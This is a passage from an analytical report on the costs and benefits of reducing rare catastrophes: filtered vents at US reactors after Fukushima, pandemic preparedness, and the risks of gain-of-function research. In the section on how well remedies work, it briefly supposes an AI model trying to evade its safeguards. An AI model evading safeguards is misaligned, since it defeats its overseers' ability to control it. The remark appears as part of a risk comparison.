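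| | Best estimate | Ten times the frequency | Ten times the frequency and $4,000 per person-rem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose to the public avoided | 0.29 | 2.90 | 5.80 |
| Radiation dose to workers avoided | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.38 |
| Damage avoided outside the plant | 0.60 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Damage avoided at the plant | 0.43 | 4.30 | 4.30 |
| Installing the filter | −15.00 | −15.00 | −15.00 |
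| Running the filter | −1.10 | −1.10 | −1.10 |
| NRC's own costs | −0.03 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| **Net benefit** | **−14.79** | **−2.74** | **+0.35** |

By the best estimate, each filter would cost $16.1 million and bring $1.3 million in benefits. Filters for all 31 reactors would cost $500 million and bring about $42 million in benefits.

### What it would take to break even

Every benefit in the table rises in proportion to the accident frequency, while the costs stay the same, so the break-even frequency is about 12 times the best estimate (16.13/1.34). That is 2.4 accidents per 10,000 reactor-years, or one every 4,150 reactor-years. Some in the industry thought a filter would cost $30 million to $45 million, which would raise the break-even frequency to 23 to 34 times the best estimate.

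The size of the harm was just as uncertain. Gas from the reactor usually bubbles through a large pool of water before it reaches the vent, and the water traps some of the radioactive material. Nobody knew how much it would trap in a real accident. The best estimate implies that a filter would avoid about $1.7 billion of damage outside the plant per accident. In a pessimistic simulation, which assumed that the pool and the plant's water sprays would trap little, the damage came to $33 billion. At the original accident frequency, avoiding that damage would be worth $11.6 million per reactor. Replacing the $0.6 million in the table with this figure still leaves a net loss of $3.8 million.

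In a similar simulation, the public health benefit rose from $0.29 million to $2.8 million. If both figures apply to the same release, the loss shrinks to $1.3 million. Valuing a person-rem at $4,000 then turns it into a gain of $1.5 million. The filter could therefore pass the cost test under pessimistic but not absurd assumptions about harm, with no change in the accident frequency.

The staff also left some harms out of the main calculation. They did not count accidents involving several reactors at one site, as happened at Fukushima. They counted the cost of shutting down undamaged reactors elsewhere, as Japan did, only in a separate sensitivity test. However, a discount rate of 7 per cent would cut the benefits by about a third.

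### Why the staff recommended filters anyway

The backfit rule doesn't require the staff to express every benefit in money. They listed eleven qualitative factors and concluded that these, together with the quantitative analysis, justified the cost of a filter. The factors had to be worth at least $14.8 million per reactor to outweigh the net loss in the best estimate, but the staff never put a value on them.

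The most important factor was defence in depth, the principle that a plant needs several layers of protection so that safety never depends on one alone. The first layer prevents the fuel from melting, the second contains the radioactive material if it does melt, and the third is emergency planning, such as evacuation. The second layer was weak at these reactors. In an earlier NRC study of one plant with a Mark I containment, the containment failed in about three-quarters of core melts. The NRC had accepted this partly because it expected few melts, since such reactors have many ways of pumping water into the core.

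But a long loss of electricity disables many of those pumps and also makes the containment harder to vent, so the two layers can fail from the same cause, as they did at Fukushima. The third layer, evacuation, would still protect people, but it would not protect farmland from contamination.

A risk analyst might object that giving weak containments extra weight under defence in depth counts them twice, because the expected harm already includes their failure. That is right if the analyst trusts the estimated frequency of core melts. Defence in depth mainly protects against that estimate being wrong, so it deserves extra weight only to the extent that the calculation understates the uncertainty.

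The staff's second argument was the uncertainty itself. As with WASH-1400, wider uncertainty around a median raises the mean, and so the expected benefits. The staff's tenfold increase corresponded roughly to the top of their 95 per cent confidence range. If the best estimate was a median and the distribution log-normal, the mean frequency was about 2.7 times higher, which would raise the benefits to $3.6 million. If the size of the harm was equally uncertain, and independent of the frequency, the benefits would be about $9.5 million, still $6.6 million less than the cost. If the best estimate was already a mean, uncertainty about the frequency would not raise the expected benefits.

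### Objections to the filters and to the argument for them

The industry's main technical objection was that a filter cleans only the gas that passes through it. At the NRC's *Briefing on Venting Systems for Mark I and II Containments* (2013), Maria Korsnick of the utility Constellation Energy Nuclear Group argued that unless operators cool the molten fuel with water, it will breach the containment and the release will bypass the filter. The cooling water also traps much of the radioactive material. She wanted the NRC to set a standard for how much material a plant must retain and let each owner choose how to meet it, with a filter or by other means.

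Plant owners had little reason to install filtered vents voluntarily. According to a presentation published by the NRC, filters don't make meltdowns less frequent or reduce liability insurance premiums "by even a nickel". The benefits go almost entirely to other people, which is a standard reason for regulation, but it doesn't show that the benefits exceed the costs.

Other critics objected that if qualitative factors can make up for a twelvefold shortfall, the cost test might never stop any proposal. *Staff Requirements* (Vietti-Cook, 2013) records that in January 2013 the commissioners asked the staff for earlier cases in which such factors had justified a change whose quantified benefits fell short of its costs. They later asked for a separate paper on how the staff should use these factors in general.

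The NRC's independent advisers discussed that paper in August 2014, in a meeting transcribed in *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Regulatory Policies and Practices Subcommittee* (2014). John Stetkar, a committee member, asked whether qualitative factors were "simply a surrogate for laziness" when the staff could have quantified the uncertainties. Fred Schofer of the NRC's staff called this "unusually harsh" and replied that the data are sometimes too poor to support a useful number. William Shack, a consultant to the committee, used the filters as an example. He complained that the staff had examined one uncertain quantity at a time and had told the commissioners that the consequences might be ten times worse without telling them how likely that was.

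Shack's complaint seems right. The log-normal calculation above is crude, but it takes only a few lines and shows roughly how far uncertainty can close the gap. The rest of the case for filters would have to depend on defence in depth or on harms missing from the sum, and the commissioners could have argued about those directly.

### The decisions of 2013 and 2015

On 19 March 2013 the commissioners declined to order filters. Daly reported that the chairman, Allison Macfarlane, and George Apostolakis supported the requirement but were outvoted by the other three commissioners. Beyond Nuclear, a campaign group, counted the vote as 4–1 against an immediate order in *NRC Commissioners vote down their staff recommendation*, because Apostolakis wanted to require filtering through the slower process of writing a general rule. In *N.R.C. Votes for Upgrades to Some Reactor Vents*, Wald (2013) reported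 that Macfarlane attributed her vote partly to her visit to Fukushima, where she had travelled past deserted villages and fallow fields.

The commissioners did order the owners to upgrade their vents so that they would work during a meltdown. That upgrade had also failed the staff's cost test, with benefits of $0.78 million against costs of $2.03 million. The majority accepted this loss of $1.25 million per reactor but not one of $14.8 million. The commissioners also told the staff to start work on a rule about filtering, which could require filters or set a standard that owners could meet with existing equipment. The NRC announced a deadline of March 2017 for the final rule.

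By June 2015 the staff had changed their minds. Satorius (2015), in *Evaluation of the Containment Protection and Release Reduction*, gave the commissioners three reasons. More detailed event trees showed that a long loss of power would melt the fuel less often than the staff had thought in 2012. Further tests of the assumptions made the staff more confident in their numbers. The owners were also now planning to pump water into the containment after a meltdown, which would prevent many of the containment failures and large releases that had worried the staff.

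Satorius also reported that filters no longer passed the first part of the backfit test. Under the NRC's 1986 safety goals, a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risks of accidental death and fatal cancer people nearby already face. The staff found that, without filters, the cancer risk from these accidents was less than a tenth of the limit. Even when they assumed that nobody evacuated, the risks stayed within the goals. By this standard, no filter could be a substantial improvement, even if it cost very little.

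But the safety goals concern deaths, and much of the harm at Fukushima was the loss of homes and land. The staff acknowledged that an accident at a plant with filters would leave less land uninhabitable and displace fewer people. Most other countries with filters had required them because they would reduce the effects of a severe accident. Unlike the NRC, those countries had not discounted that benefit by the accident's low probability.

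The staff still wanted a rule to make the improved vents and the water pumping permanent requirements. The commissioners decided against even that on 19 August 2015, the date given in the NRC's *Staff Requirements Memoranda (SRM) for 2015 Commission Papers*. They told the staff to stop work on the rule, according to the NRC's own account, reproduced in Michele Kearney's Nuclear Wire's *Hardened Vents and Filtration* (2017). The vote was 3–1, with Jeff Baran dissenting, according to TMIA's *Markey* (2015), a press release from Senator Edward Markey, who supported the filters. The order to improve the vents remained in force.

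In 2022 the NRC raised one of the main inputs, the value of a person-rem, to $5,200, based on a value of a statistical life of about $9 million. With that figure and the rest of the 2012 calculation unchanged, a filter would break even if accidents were about nine times as frequent as the best estimate, instead of twelve times.

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which could push the result the other way. In it he told the NRC to reconsider the assumption that harm from radiation is proportional to dose even at very low doses. Adding up person-rems depends on this assumption, and most of the dose in the staff's simulations came from long-term exposure at low levels. He also told the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety in its decisions.

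### What the accident record settled

The staff's best estimate was one accident per 50,000 reactor-years, far below the historical rate of reactor meltdowns. The table below keeps the staff's other figures from 2012 and changes only the accident frequency.

| Source of the accident frequency | Reactor-years per accident | Net benefit of a filter |
|---|---|---|
| NRC staff's best estimate, 2012 | 50,000 | −$14.8 million |
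| WASH-1400 estimate, 1975 | 20,000 | −$12.8 million |
| World record to date, counting Fukushima once | 6,700 | −$6.1 million |
| World record to date, counting each reactor | 4,000 | +$0.6 million |
| World record soon after Fukushima, counting each reactor | 3,000 | +$6.2 million |

So a filter passes or fails the cost test depending on whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three. None of these world rates comes from quite the right reference class. A filter would have made little difference at Three Mile Island, where the containment held, or at Chernobyl, which had no containment of this kind. Counting only reactors with Mark I and Mark II containments would leave the three meltdowns at Fukushima, but would exclude most of the 20,000 reactor-years. Even that rate might be too high for American plants today, because their owners added portable pumps and generators after 2011.

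The record still narrowed the dispute greatly. The benefits of a filter in the table range from $1.3 million to about $22 million, so a $1 million filter would have passed at every frequency and a $25 million filter would have failed at every one. The actual cost, $16 million, fell inside the range. The evidence for the invented AI testing rule was much weaker, because a clean record of 200 model releases could not rule out a yearly probability of catastrophe 3,600 times the break-even level.

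More years of reactor operation would narrow the range further, but the NRC still wouldn't know how much radioactive material the water pool traps, since estimating that depends on tests and on the details of very rare accidents. The estimated damage outside the plant varied almost twentyfold with the amount assumed to be trapped, more than the accident frequency varied across the table. The commissioners would also have to decide how much it matters that people can't go home after an accident that kills none of them.

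## Pandemic preparedness: using the record of past outbreaks

Pandemic analysts have a longer record than the NRC had, with hundreds of documented epidemics since 1600, but the deadliest ones are rare. According to *Global health 2050*, at least four influenza pandemics and two global coronavirus outbreaks occurred between the 1918 flu and Covid-19, all far less deadly than Covid-19. Two very deadly pandemics in about a century are too few to give a reliable rate, so analysts use the smaller epidemics to learn about the larger ones.

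### From old epidemics to a yearly probability

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) measures an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people worldwide. The 1918 flu killed 32 million people over three years, an intensity of 5.7. Covid's intensity was about 0.33 in its first 72 weeks.

The researchers first had to decide which epidemics to count. They merged simultaneous outbreaks of the same disease into one. They left out diseases that are still spreading, such as HIV, and epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, because they wanted to see how diseases behave without medicine. Since it was often hard to tell how a modern epidemic had ended, they dropped everything after 1945. That left 395 epidemics, 182 of them with usable death tolls.

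About 62 per cent of these had an intensity below 0.001, equivalent to some 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. To the rest they fitted a generalised Pareto distribution, a curve that hydrologists also use for extreme floods. The chance that an epidemic reaches an intensity of at least *i* is:

H(*i*) = 0.38 × (1 + 1.41 × (*i* − 0.001) / 0.0113)^(−1/1.41)

This curve has a heavy tail, so a few very large events account for most of the expected loss. Among large epidemics, one ten times as intense is only about five times as rare.

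The last step is to estimate how often epidemics now start, which Marani and colleagues did using the years 2000 to 2019. *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Snyder and Tan, 2023) reuses their curve and counts a detectable epidemic in seven of those twenty years, a rate of 0.35 a year. The curve implies that 2.7 per cent of epidemics are at least as intense as Covid, so the yearly probability of one is about 0.9 per cent, or roughly once a century. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic at least as intense as Covid occurs once in 129 years, and one at least as intense as the 1918 flu once in 877 years.

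Those figures come from a correction the journal printed in March 2023. Marani and colleagues originally published 59 and 400 years. The original summary also put the chance of living through a pandemic like Covid at 38 per cent. The corrected figure is 17 per cent, and it is for a pandemic eight times as intense as Covid, a level Covid would have reached in some countries without distancing and other controls, according to some models. For Covid as it actually happened, once in 129 years implies a 54 per cent chance over a century.

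The published range for Covid's recurrence time, 120 to 140 years, is much too narrow. Marani and colleagues calculated their ranges by varying the historical death tolls by up to 50 per cent, which leaves out the uncertainty from counting so few recent epidemics. A count of seven epidemics in twenty years is consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 3 to 14 over the same period. This uncertainty alone widens the range to 50 to 260 years.

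The estimate also depends on the period chosen, because epidemics have started much more often in some periods than in others. By the same method, a pandemic like the 1918 flu was a once-in-181-years event when it happened. Marani and colleagues warn that environmental change could triple the rate at which new diseases emerge, which would shorten the estimated interval from 877 years to 292.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues give a newer, higher estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They put the chance of a respiratory pandemic that kills at least as many people as Covid at 2 to 3 per cent a year. The estimate comes from 100,000 simulations of the coming year, in which viruses jump from animals to people, spread by air travel and are countered by public-health measures of varying quality. They argue that the historical record is a small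 sample of what could happen and tends to understate the chance of extreme pandemics. Simulations can include events that have never happened, but these results depend on many uncertain inputs and exclude laboratory accidents and deliberate releases.

### How the largest events dominate the mean

Marani and colleagues' curve can show how much each size of epidemic contributes to expected deaths. The shares below are rounded and cover epidemics above the 0.001 threshold. They are based on the assumption that no epidemic can be more intense than 17.8, the limit Glennerster and colleagues chose.

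| Intensity | Share of epidemics | Share of expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Below Covid | 93% | 14% |
| Between Covid and the 1918 flu | 6% | 32% |
| At least the 1918 flu | 1% | 55% |

The record of past outbreaks is a fair guide to how often moderate epidemics happen. But more than half of the expected deaths come from epidemics at least as intense as the worst one in the data, so estimates of those deaths rely on extrapolation.

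The extrapolation also has no natural stopping point short of human extinction. An epidemic ten times as intense kills ten times as many people a year and is about five times as rare, so each tenfold step up adds roughly twice as many expected deaths as the step before. Without an upper limit, expected deaths would be infinite. Glennerster and colleagues set their limit using the highest credible estimate of deaths in the 1918 flu, 100 million. When they extended the curve to extinction instead, their estimate of the yearly loss from pandemics doubled.

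Under other methods, too, the most severe events account for most deaths. In Madhav and colleagues' simulations, the 1.4 per cent of events that kill more than 50 million people account for 68 per cent of all deaths. *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017), which considers only influenza, estimates 0.93 expected deaths per 10,000 people per year from severe pandemics and 0.05 from moderate ones, so severe pandemics account for 95 per cent of the total.

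*Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* criticizes a 2022 estimate by Bernstein and colleagues, of 3.3 million deaths a year from outbreaks since 1918, for giving one old disaster too much weight. The 1918 flu alone raises that average almost tenfold, and it happened before antibiotics, which would now save many of the people who catch bacterial pneumonia after influenza. This is a good reason not to use the 1918 death toll to forecast what the same virus would do today. But leaving out 1918 altogether would assume that nothing so deadly can happen again, and a single event can't show how much safer medicine has made us.

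### From deaths to dollars

Fan and colleagues calibrated their model on historical influenza pandemics and modelling for the insurance industry. They estimated 720,000 expected deaths a year and a yearly loss of about $500 billion, or 0.6 per cent of global income. Lost income makes up only about a sixth of that loss, so earlier studies that ignored the value of lives greatly understated it.

Glennerster and colleagues included all pathogens and estimated losses of $712 billion a year. Deaths account for $519 billion of this. They valued a statistical life at $1.3 million, a world average that is far below the US figure because people in poorer countries have less to spend on reducing their risks. Another $112 billion is lost output, which they projected from just five outbreaks (the 1918 flu, SARS, Ebola, Zika and Covid). The remaining $81 billion is the future earnings that pupils lose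 when schools close. They assumed that closures rise and fall with lost output, as they did during Covid.

The two totals are closer than the estimates behind them:

| | Covid-scale pandemic | 1918-scale pandemic | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marani and colleagues (corrected) | Once in 129 years | Once in 877 years | About 240,000 |
| Fan and colleagues (influenza only) | Not estimated | Once in 100–200 years | 720,000 |
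| Madhav and colleagues (respiratory diseases) | Once in 33–50 years | Once in 200–333 years | 2.5 million |

Glennerster and colleagues' version of the curve implies the figure of 240,000. Fan and colleagues define a 1918-scale pandemic as one that would kill 21 to 33 million people today, while the other two rows define it by the share of the world's population that died. Even so, the expected deaths differ by a factor of ten. The dollar totals are close mainly because Glennerster and colleagues put a higher value on each death and assume that this value will grow with incomes.

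### The return on spare vaccine capacity

A large expected loss justifies a programme only if the programme reduces it. Glennerster and colleagues analysed a programme that would spend $60 billion upfront and then $5 billion a year on factories and supplies for making vaccines. In a pandemic, the world could then vaccinate 70 per cent of its population within six months, about seven months sooner than if it began building this capacity when the pandemic arrived.

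They compared the two policies up to the end of the next pandemic at least half as intense as Covid, in present values at a discount rate of 4 per cent:

| Billions of dollars | Build in advance | Build during the pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefits | 785 | 246 |
| Expected costs, after renting out idle capacity | 50 | 15 |
| **Net benefit** | **735** | **231** |

Building in advance is better by $504 billion. The assumptions that matter most are the discount rate, the frequency and maximum intensity of pandemics, and the share of the harm that vaccines can still prevent after treatments and other measures have taken effect. In the main estimate, that share is 50 per cent; at 30 per cent, the gain falls to $288 billion. Halving the assumed frequency of pandemics reduces the gain to $293 billion, and a discount rate of 2 per cent raises it to more than $1 trillion.

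Glennerster and colleagues also found that the programme would stop being worthwhile only if pandemics were 20 times rarer than in their main estimate. That estimate already implies the fewest deaths of the three, so the disagreement over frequency hardly matters for this decision. The case for filtered vents was much less clear-cut, because the plausible accident rates lay on both sides of the break-even point. The vaccine programme could still fail in ways that get little weight in the model, for example if the reserved factories did not work when needed. One company's reserve capacity in the United States did fail during Covid because of contamination.

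### How well the remedies work

We can estimate the benefits of pandemic preparedness more reliably than those of preventing AI catastrophes because researchers have tested many of the remedies on real diseases. In Pfizer's main trial of its Covid vaccine, which randomised about 43,000 people, vaccinated participants had 95 per cent fewer symptomatic cases. A vaccine for the next pathogen still isn't guaranteed, since researchers worked on HIV for decades without producing one. Glennerster and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 20 per cent chance that no vaccine succeeds.

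The evidence on masks is weaker. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics*, by Glennerster, Che and colleagues, cites a randomised trial in Bangladesh in which free surgical masks reduced symptomatic infections by over 11 per cent. But a 2023 Cochrane review by Tom Jefferson and colleagues pooled the randomised trials and found that wearing masks in the community probably made little or no difference, although many participants had not worn them consistently. Distancing is even harder to evaluate, because governments imposed it on whole populations when infections were already rising, and people also stayed at home voluntarily. Researchers can measure how many days a surveillance system takes to detect an outbreak, but they need a model to estimate how many deaths an earlier warning would prevent.

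These disputes are about the size of effects that researchers have at least observed and can study again each flu season. AI developers can likewise test safeguards against everyday misuse. A vaccine that works on a mild strain often works on a related deadly one, but it is much less clear that the results of these AI tests would apply to a model trying to evade its safeguards.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

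In early 1976 an influenza virus infected about 200 young men at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Richard Krause, then the new director of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the illness was reported to be mild, apart from one or two deaths. But scientists thought the virus was a direct descendant of the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008* gives an estimate of 546,000 American deaths in that pandemic.

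There was no agreed probability that the virus would spread. The virologist Edwin Kilbourne wrote in the *New York Times* that influenza pandemics came every 11 years. That interval fitted the recent pandemics, but they were a very short record from which to infer a cycle. After 1968, the next pandemic caused by a new influenza strain came in 2009.

David Sencer, director of the Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing in a memo that the government could tolerate unnecessary spending better than unnecessary deaths. This reasoning is close to maximin, since it compares the worst outcomes of acting and waiting regardless of how likely they are. President Ford announced the programme in March, Congress provided $135 million, and vaccinations began on 1 October.

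About 45 million people received the vaccine in ten weeks. Doctors then reported cases of Guillain–Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials stopped the campaign on 16 December, and the virus never spread beyond Fort Dix. Epidemiologists led by Lawrence Schonberger later estimated nearly one extra case of the syndrome per 100,000 vaccinations, or roughly 450 in total.

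A rough calculation gives the probability of a pandemic at which the campaign would break even. The $135 million is worth about $0.8 billion today. If 30 of the extra patients died, and each non-fatal case is valued at $1 million, the side effects add about $0.7 billion. A pandemic as deadly per head as that of 1918 would have killed about 1.15 million Americans. If the vaccinations had prevented a tenth of those deaths, the benefit would have been $1.15 trillion, so the break-even probability is about one in 770. For a pandemic a tenth as deadly, it is about one in 77.

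On this reading, Ford was right to act on what he knew in March. A new virus had just spread among soldiers, and few young people had any immunity to it, so it would have been hard to argue that the risk was below these thresholds. Sencer and Millar (2006), both insiders in the campaign, also defend the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*. They think officials should err towards overreacting when lives are at stake.

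The opposing reading is that officials treated making the vaccine and giving it as one decision. They could have manufactured it in the spring and stockpiled it until a second outbreak appeared, as some scientists proposed. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for not planning to reconsider the decision as evidence came in. By October, the southern hemisphere's winter had passed without a sign of the virus. If waiting for a second outbreak would have halved the vaccine's benefit, then vaccinating at once was worth the side effects only if the chance of a 1918-scale pandemic was still above about one in 800, or one in 80 for the milder kind.

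The second reading seems more persuasive. Making the vaccine was an inexpensive precaution, but the case for giving it to healthy people had weakened greatly by the time the campaign began. Officials couldn't have foreseen the neurological cases, but they knew that vaccinating tens of millions of people might reveal side effects too rare to show up in trials.

### Why governments spend less than the sums justify

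Vaccine makers have little reason to build spare capacity themselves. Glennerster, Che and colleagues note that Covid vaccines sold for less than $60 a course in 2022, compared with an estimated social value of $6,200. Charging anything near that value in a pandemic would cause public outrage, so a company can't expect to recover the cost of a factory that stands idle for decades.

Governments could pay instead, but each would prefer that others did, because capacity built in advance in one country leaves more vaccine for everyone else. This can't fully explain why governments don't pay, since Glennerster and colleagues estimate that the United States would gain $61 billion from its own programme even if no other country joined in.

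Politicians' incentives probably matter more. By the curve above, a government in office for four years has about a 94 per cent chance of seeing no pandemic large enough to justify using the extra capacity. Its successors would get most of the credit for preparing. Madhav and colleagues describe a cycle of "panic and neglect", in which funding arrives after an emergency and soon stops. Officials can also be removed for acting, as Sencer was by the next administration in 1977.

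Some of the reluctance may be reasonable. Spending on pandemic preparedness competes with spending on tuberculosis and malaria, which kill people every year, and a health minister may not want to give up guaranteed benefits for an average benefit that depends so heavily on rare, extreme pandemics. That is a fair objection to open-ended preparedness budgets, but a much weaker one to the vaccine programme, which would pass a cost-benefit test even if the risk were a small fraction of the estimate.

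Policy in 2025 and 2026 has mostly moved away from the spending that these calculations support. In August 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services began winding down 22 projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million. The department said such vaccines protected poorly against respiratory infections, which many vaccine researchers disputed. Glennerster and colleagues considered mRNA particularly useful for pandemics because it appears easier to scale up quickly than many other vaccine technologies. The United States also left the World Health Organization in January 2026. The organization's other members had adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but it doesn't commit any country to a particular sum.

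International funding for pandemic preparedness is well below the estimated need. In 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated the shortfall at about $10.5 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank set up that year to help fill it, awarded less than $2 billion in grants in its first three years.

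## Gain-of-function research: risks in numbers, benefits in words

Gain-of-function research here means experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible or more deadly. Among pandemic risks, an accident in such research most resembles the worst risks from AI. The researchers create the hazard themselves, they expect the same work to protect people, and the few possible precedents are disputed. The influenza virus that spread worldwide in 1977 may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial, and scientists and governments still disagree about whether Covid began with a laboratory accident.

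The controversy started in 2011, after teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin made versions of H5N1 bird flu that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. H5N1 rarely passes from person to person, but it had killed about 60 per cent of people with confirmed infections. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes how the scientists agreed in January 2012 to a 60-day pause, which lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for such work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS while it arranged an assessment of the risks and benefits. Scientists had already begun publishing their own estimates.

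### Multiplying the steps to a pandemic

Before a laboratory accident can cause a pandemic, a worker has to catch the virus, the laboratory has to miss the infection or fail to isolate the worker, the worker has to infect people outside, and the outbreak has to spread despite local efforts to contain it. Analysts multiply the probabilities of these steps, as nuclear analysts do along one path of an event tree. They then multiply the result by the number of deaths in a pandemic to get the expected deaths per laboratory-year (one laboratory working for one year).

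The best-known data on laboratory infections come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). From 2004 to 2010, it recorded four infections at laboratories with the second-highest of four safety levels. Laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens ran for a total of 2,044 laboratory-years in that time, which gives a rate of about one infection per 500 laboratory-years. The rate at the second-highest level was probably higher, because the total includes laboratories at other levels.

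Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The consequences of a lab escape of a potential pandemic pathogen*, counted all four infections as undetected or unreported, so their annual risk of one in 500 per laboratory covers both infection and the failure to detect or report it. At that rate, ten laboratories working for ten years have an 18 per cent chance of at least one escape (1 − 0.998^100). They put the chance that an infected worker starts a pandemic at 1 to 30 per cent, so the chance of a pandemic over the ten years is between 0.2 and 5 per cent.

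Their headline figure of 27 per cent is a worst case. It uses an escape rate of 2.4 per cent a year, from an official assessment that put the chance of an escape from a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas at 70 per cent over 50 years. The Department of Homeland Security later cut the 50-year estimate to 0.11 per cent, more than 600 times lower. A National Research Council committee rejected the new figure, partly because of "overly optimistic and unsupported estimates of human error rates".

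Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, also started from one infection per 500 laboratory-years. They estimated a 5 to 60 per cent chance that an infected worker would set off global spread. They assumed the pandemic would infect 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population and kill 1 to 60 per cent of those infected, which gave 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The paper gives 2 million deaths for the mildest such pandemic. This looks like an error for 20 million, since the inputs give 17 million and only 20 million produces the expected 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year.

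Fouchier replied in January 2015 in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*. He pointed out that none of the infections in the CDC's record involved a virus, and estimated the infection rate at below one per 70,000 person-years. He assumed that his laboratory's sealed cabinets, training and practice of working in pairs cut the rate at least tenfold. He then reduced it by another 65 per cent for vaccination and 80 per cent for prompt antiviral treatment. The result was less than one infection per million years for a laboratory with ten workers.

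Fouchier started from the same 5 to 60 per cent chance of spread as his critics. He divided it by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 because quarantine would leave the worker with at most one contact, and by 2 because the virus had adapted to ferrets, not people. He concluded that an infection from his laboratory would spread far less often than once in 33 billion years.

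| | Klotz and Sylvester | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infections per laboratory-year | 1 in 500 | 1 in 500 | Below 1 in 1 million |
| Chance that an infection spreads | 1–30% | 5–60% | 0.00025–0.003% |
| Pandemics per laboratory-year | 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Below 1 in 33 billion |

### Where the gap comes from

Fouchier's result is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The infection rates differ by a factor of 2,000 and the chances of spread by a factor of 20,000, so spread accounts for more of the gap. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, accepted Fouchier's infection rate but put the chance of spread at 10 per cent. Assuming a pandemic would kill 140 million people, that gives 14 expected deaths per laboratory-year, compared with at most 0.004 using Fouchier's chance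 of spread.

Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, disputed both parts of his estimate. A record of *n* laboratory-years with no viral infections excludes only rates above 3/*n*, the rule for clean records used earlier for AI models. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15 per cent, hardly lower than the 0.2 per cent they had used. They called the tenfold allowance for better precautions arbitrary. They also noted that many workers in the CDC's record already had vaccines and prompt treatment, so lowering the estimate to allow for these measures counts their benefit twice.

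They estimated that a vaccine and an antiviral together would cut the amount of virus a worker sheds by a factor of 5 to 8, not 100. Their more damaging objection was that treatment and quarantine can't help unless somebody notices the exposure. A simulation cited by Klotz and Sylvester put the chance that an escape goes undetected at 5 to 15 per cent. If one infection in ten goes unnoticed, measures that depend on noticing it can reduce the chance of spread at most tenfold, however well they work in the other nine cases. Fouchier multiplied the effects of several such measures as if they failed independently, much as WASH-1400 did with some reactor safety systems.

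Fouchier argued that electronic monitoring makes an unnoticed exposure unlikely in his laboratory. But in all three of the CDC's publicised accidents of 2014, staff took dangerous material out of containment because they wrongly thought it was harmless or uncontaminated. Alarms on the original equipment would not have detected these mistakes. Fouchier is probably right that a well-run laboratory is much safer than the CDC average, but his evidence can't support a risk estimate anywhere near as low as one in 33 billion.

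The size of the pandemic is also very uncertain. In a later manuscript, Klotz (2019) calculated 8,700 expected deaths per laboratory-year using one fatality rate and 109 using another.

### What Gryphon Scientific could measure

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, hired Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy in Maryland, to carry out the official assessment. CIDRAP's *GOF risk-benefit analysis unveiled ahead of NSABB debate* reported that the contract was worth $1.1 million and that the version released in December 2015 was 1,001 pages long. The final version followed in April 2016.

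*Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016), a presentation by the study's leader, describes how the analysts drew fault trees for laboratory accidents and simulated the outbreaks that might follow. For each pathogen, they then compared the risk of working with a modified strain to that of working with the natural one.

NIH had wanted an absolute risk, but the firm could offer only a relative one. Ritterson and Casagrande (2017) explain why in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed*. Human error was the main source of risk, but the analysts found only one source of error rates from biological workplaces, a study of animal bites among veterinary technicians in Minnesota. They took the other rates from aerospace and nuclear power. The United States had no comprehensive record of laboratory accidents and near misses, and nobody knew how many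 high-containment laboratories it had. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Klotz, 2019), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, also attributes most potential exposures to human error, 67 per cent in one set of US data and 79 per cent in another.

Comparing the risk from a modified strain with the risk from the natural one avoids part of this problem. If workers spill things ten times as often as the analysts assumed, the risk from both strains rises, and the ratio stays about the same. But a government can't judge from the ratio alone whether either risk is acceptable.

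The study's main finding was that an influenza strain that spread as easily as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5 per cent of the people it infected would pose a greater risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. Every other combination of traits the analysts considered was less risky than the natural 1918 virus, which some laboratories already study. They also found that most laboratory infections would not spread further. For seasonal influenza, about 2 per cent would start a local outbreak, and about 20 per cent of those outbreaks would become a pandemic.

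The analysts used a form of break-even analysis for theft and sabotage. They calculated that if someone covertly infected a member of the public once every 50 to 200 years, the risk would equal that from accidents. Based on past incidents, they thought this frequency was realistic enough that security deserved as much attention as safety. This is one of the most useful calculations in the study because they could reach that conclusion without estimating the probability of an attack.

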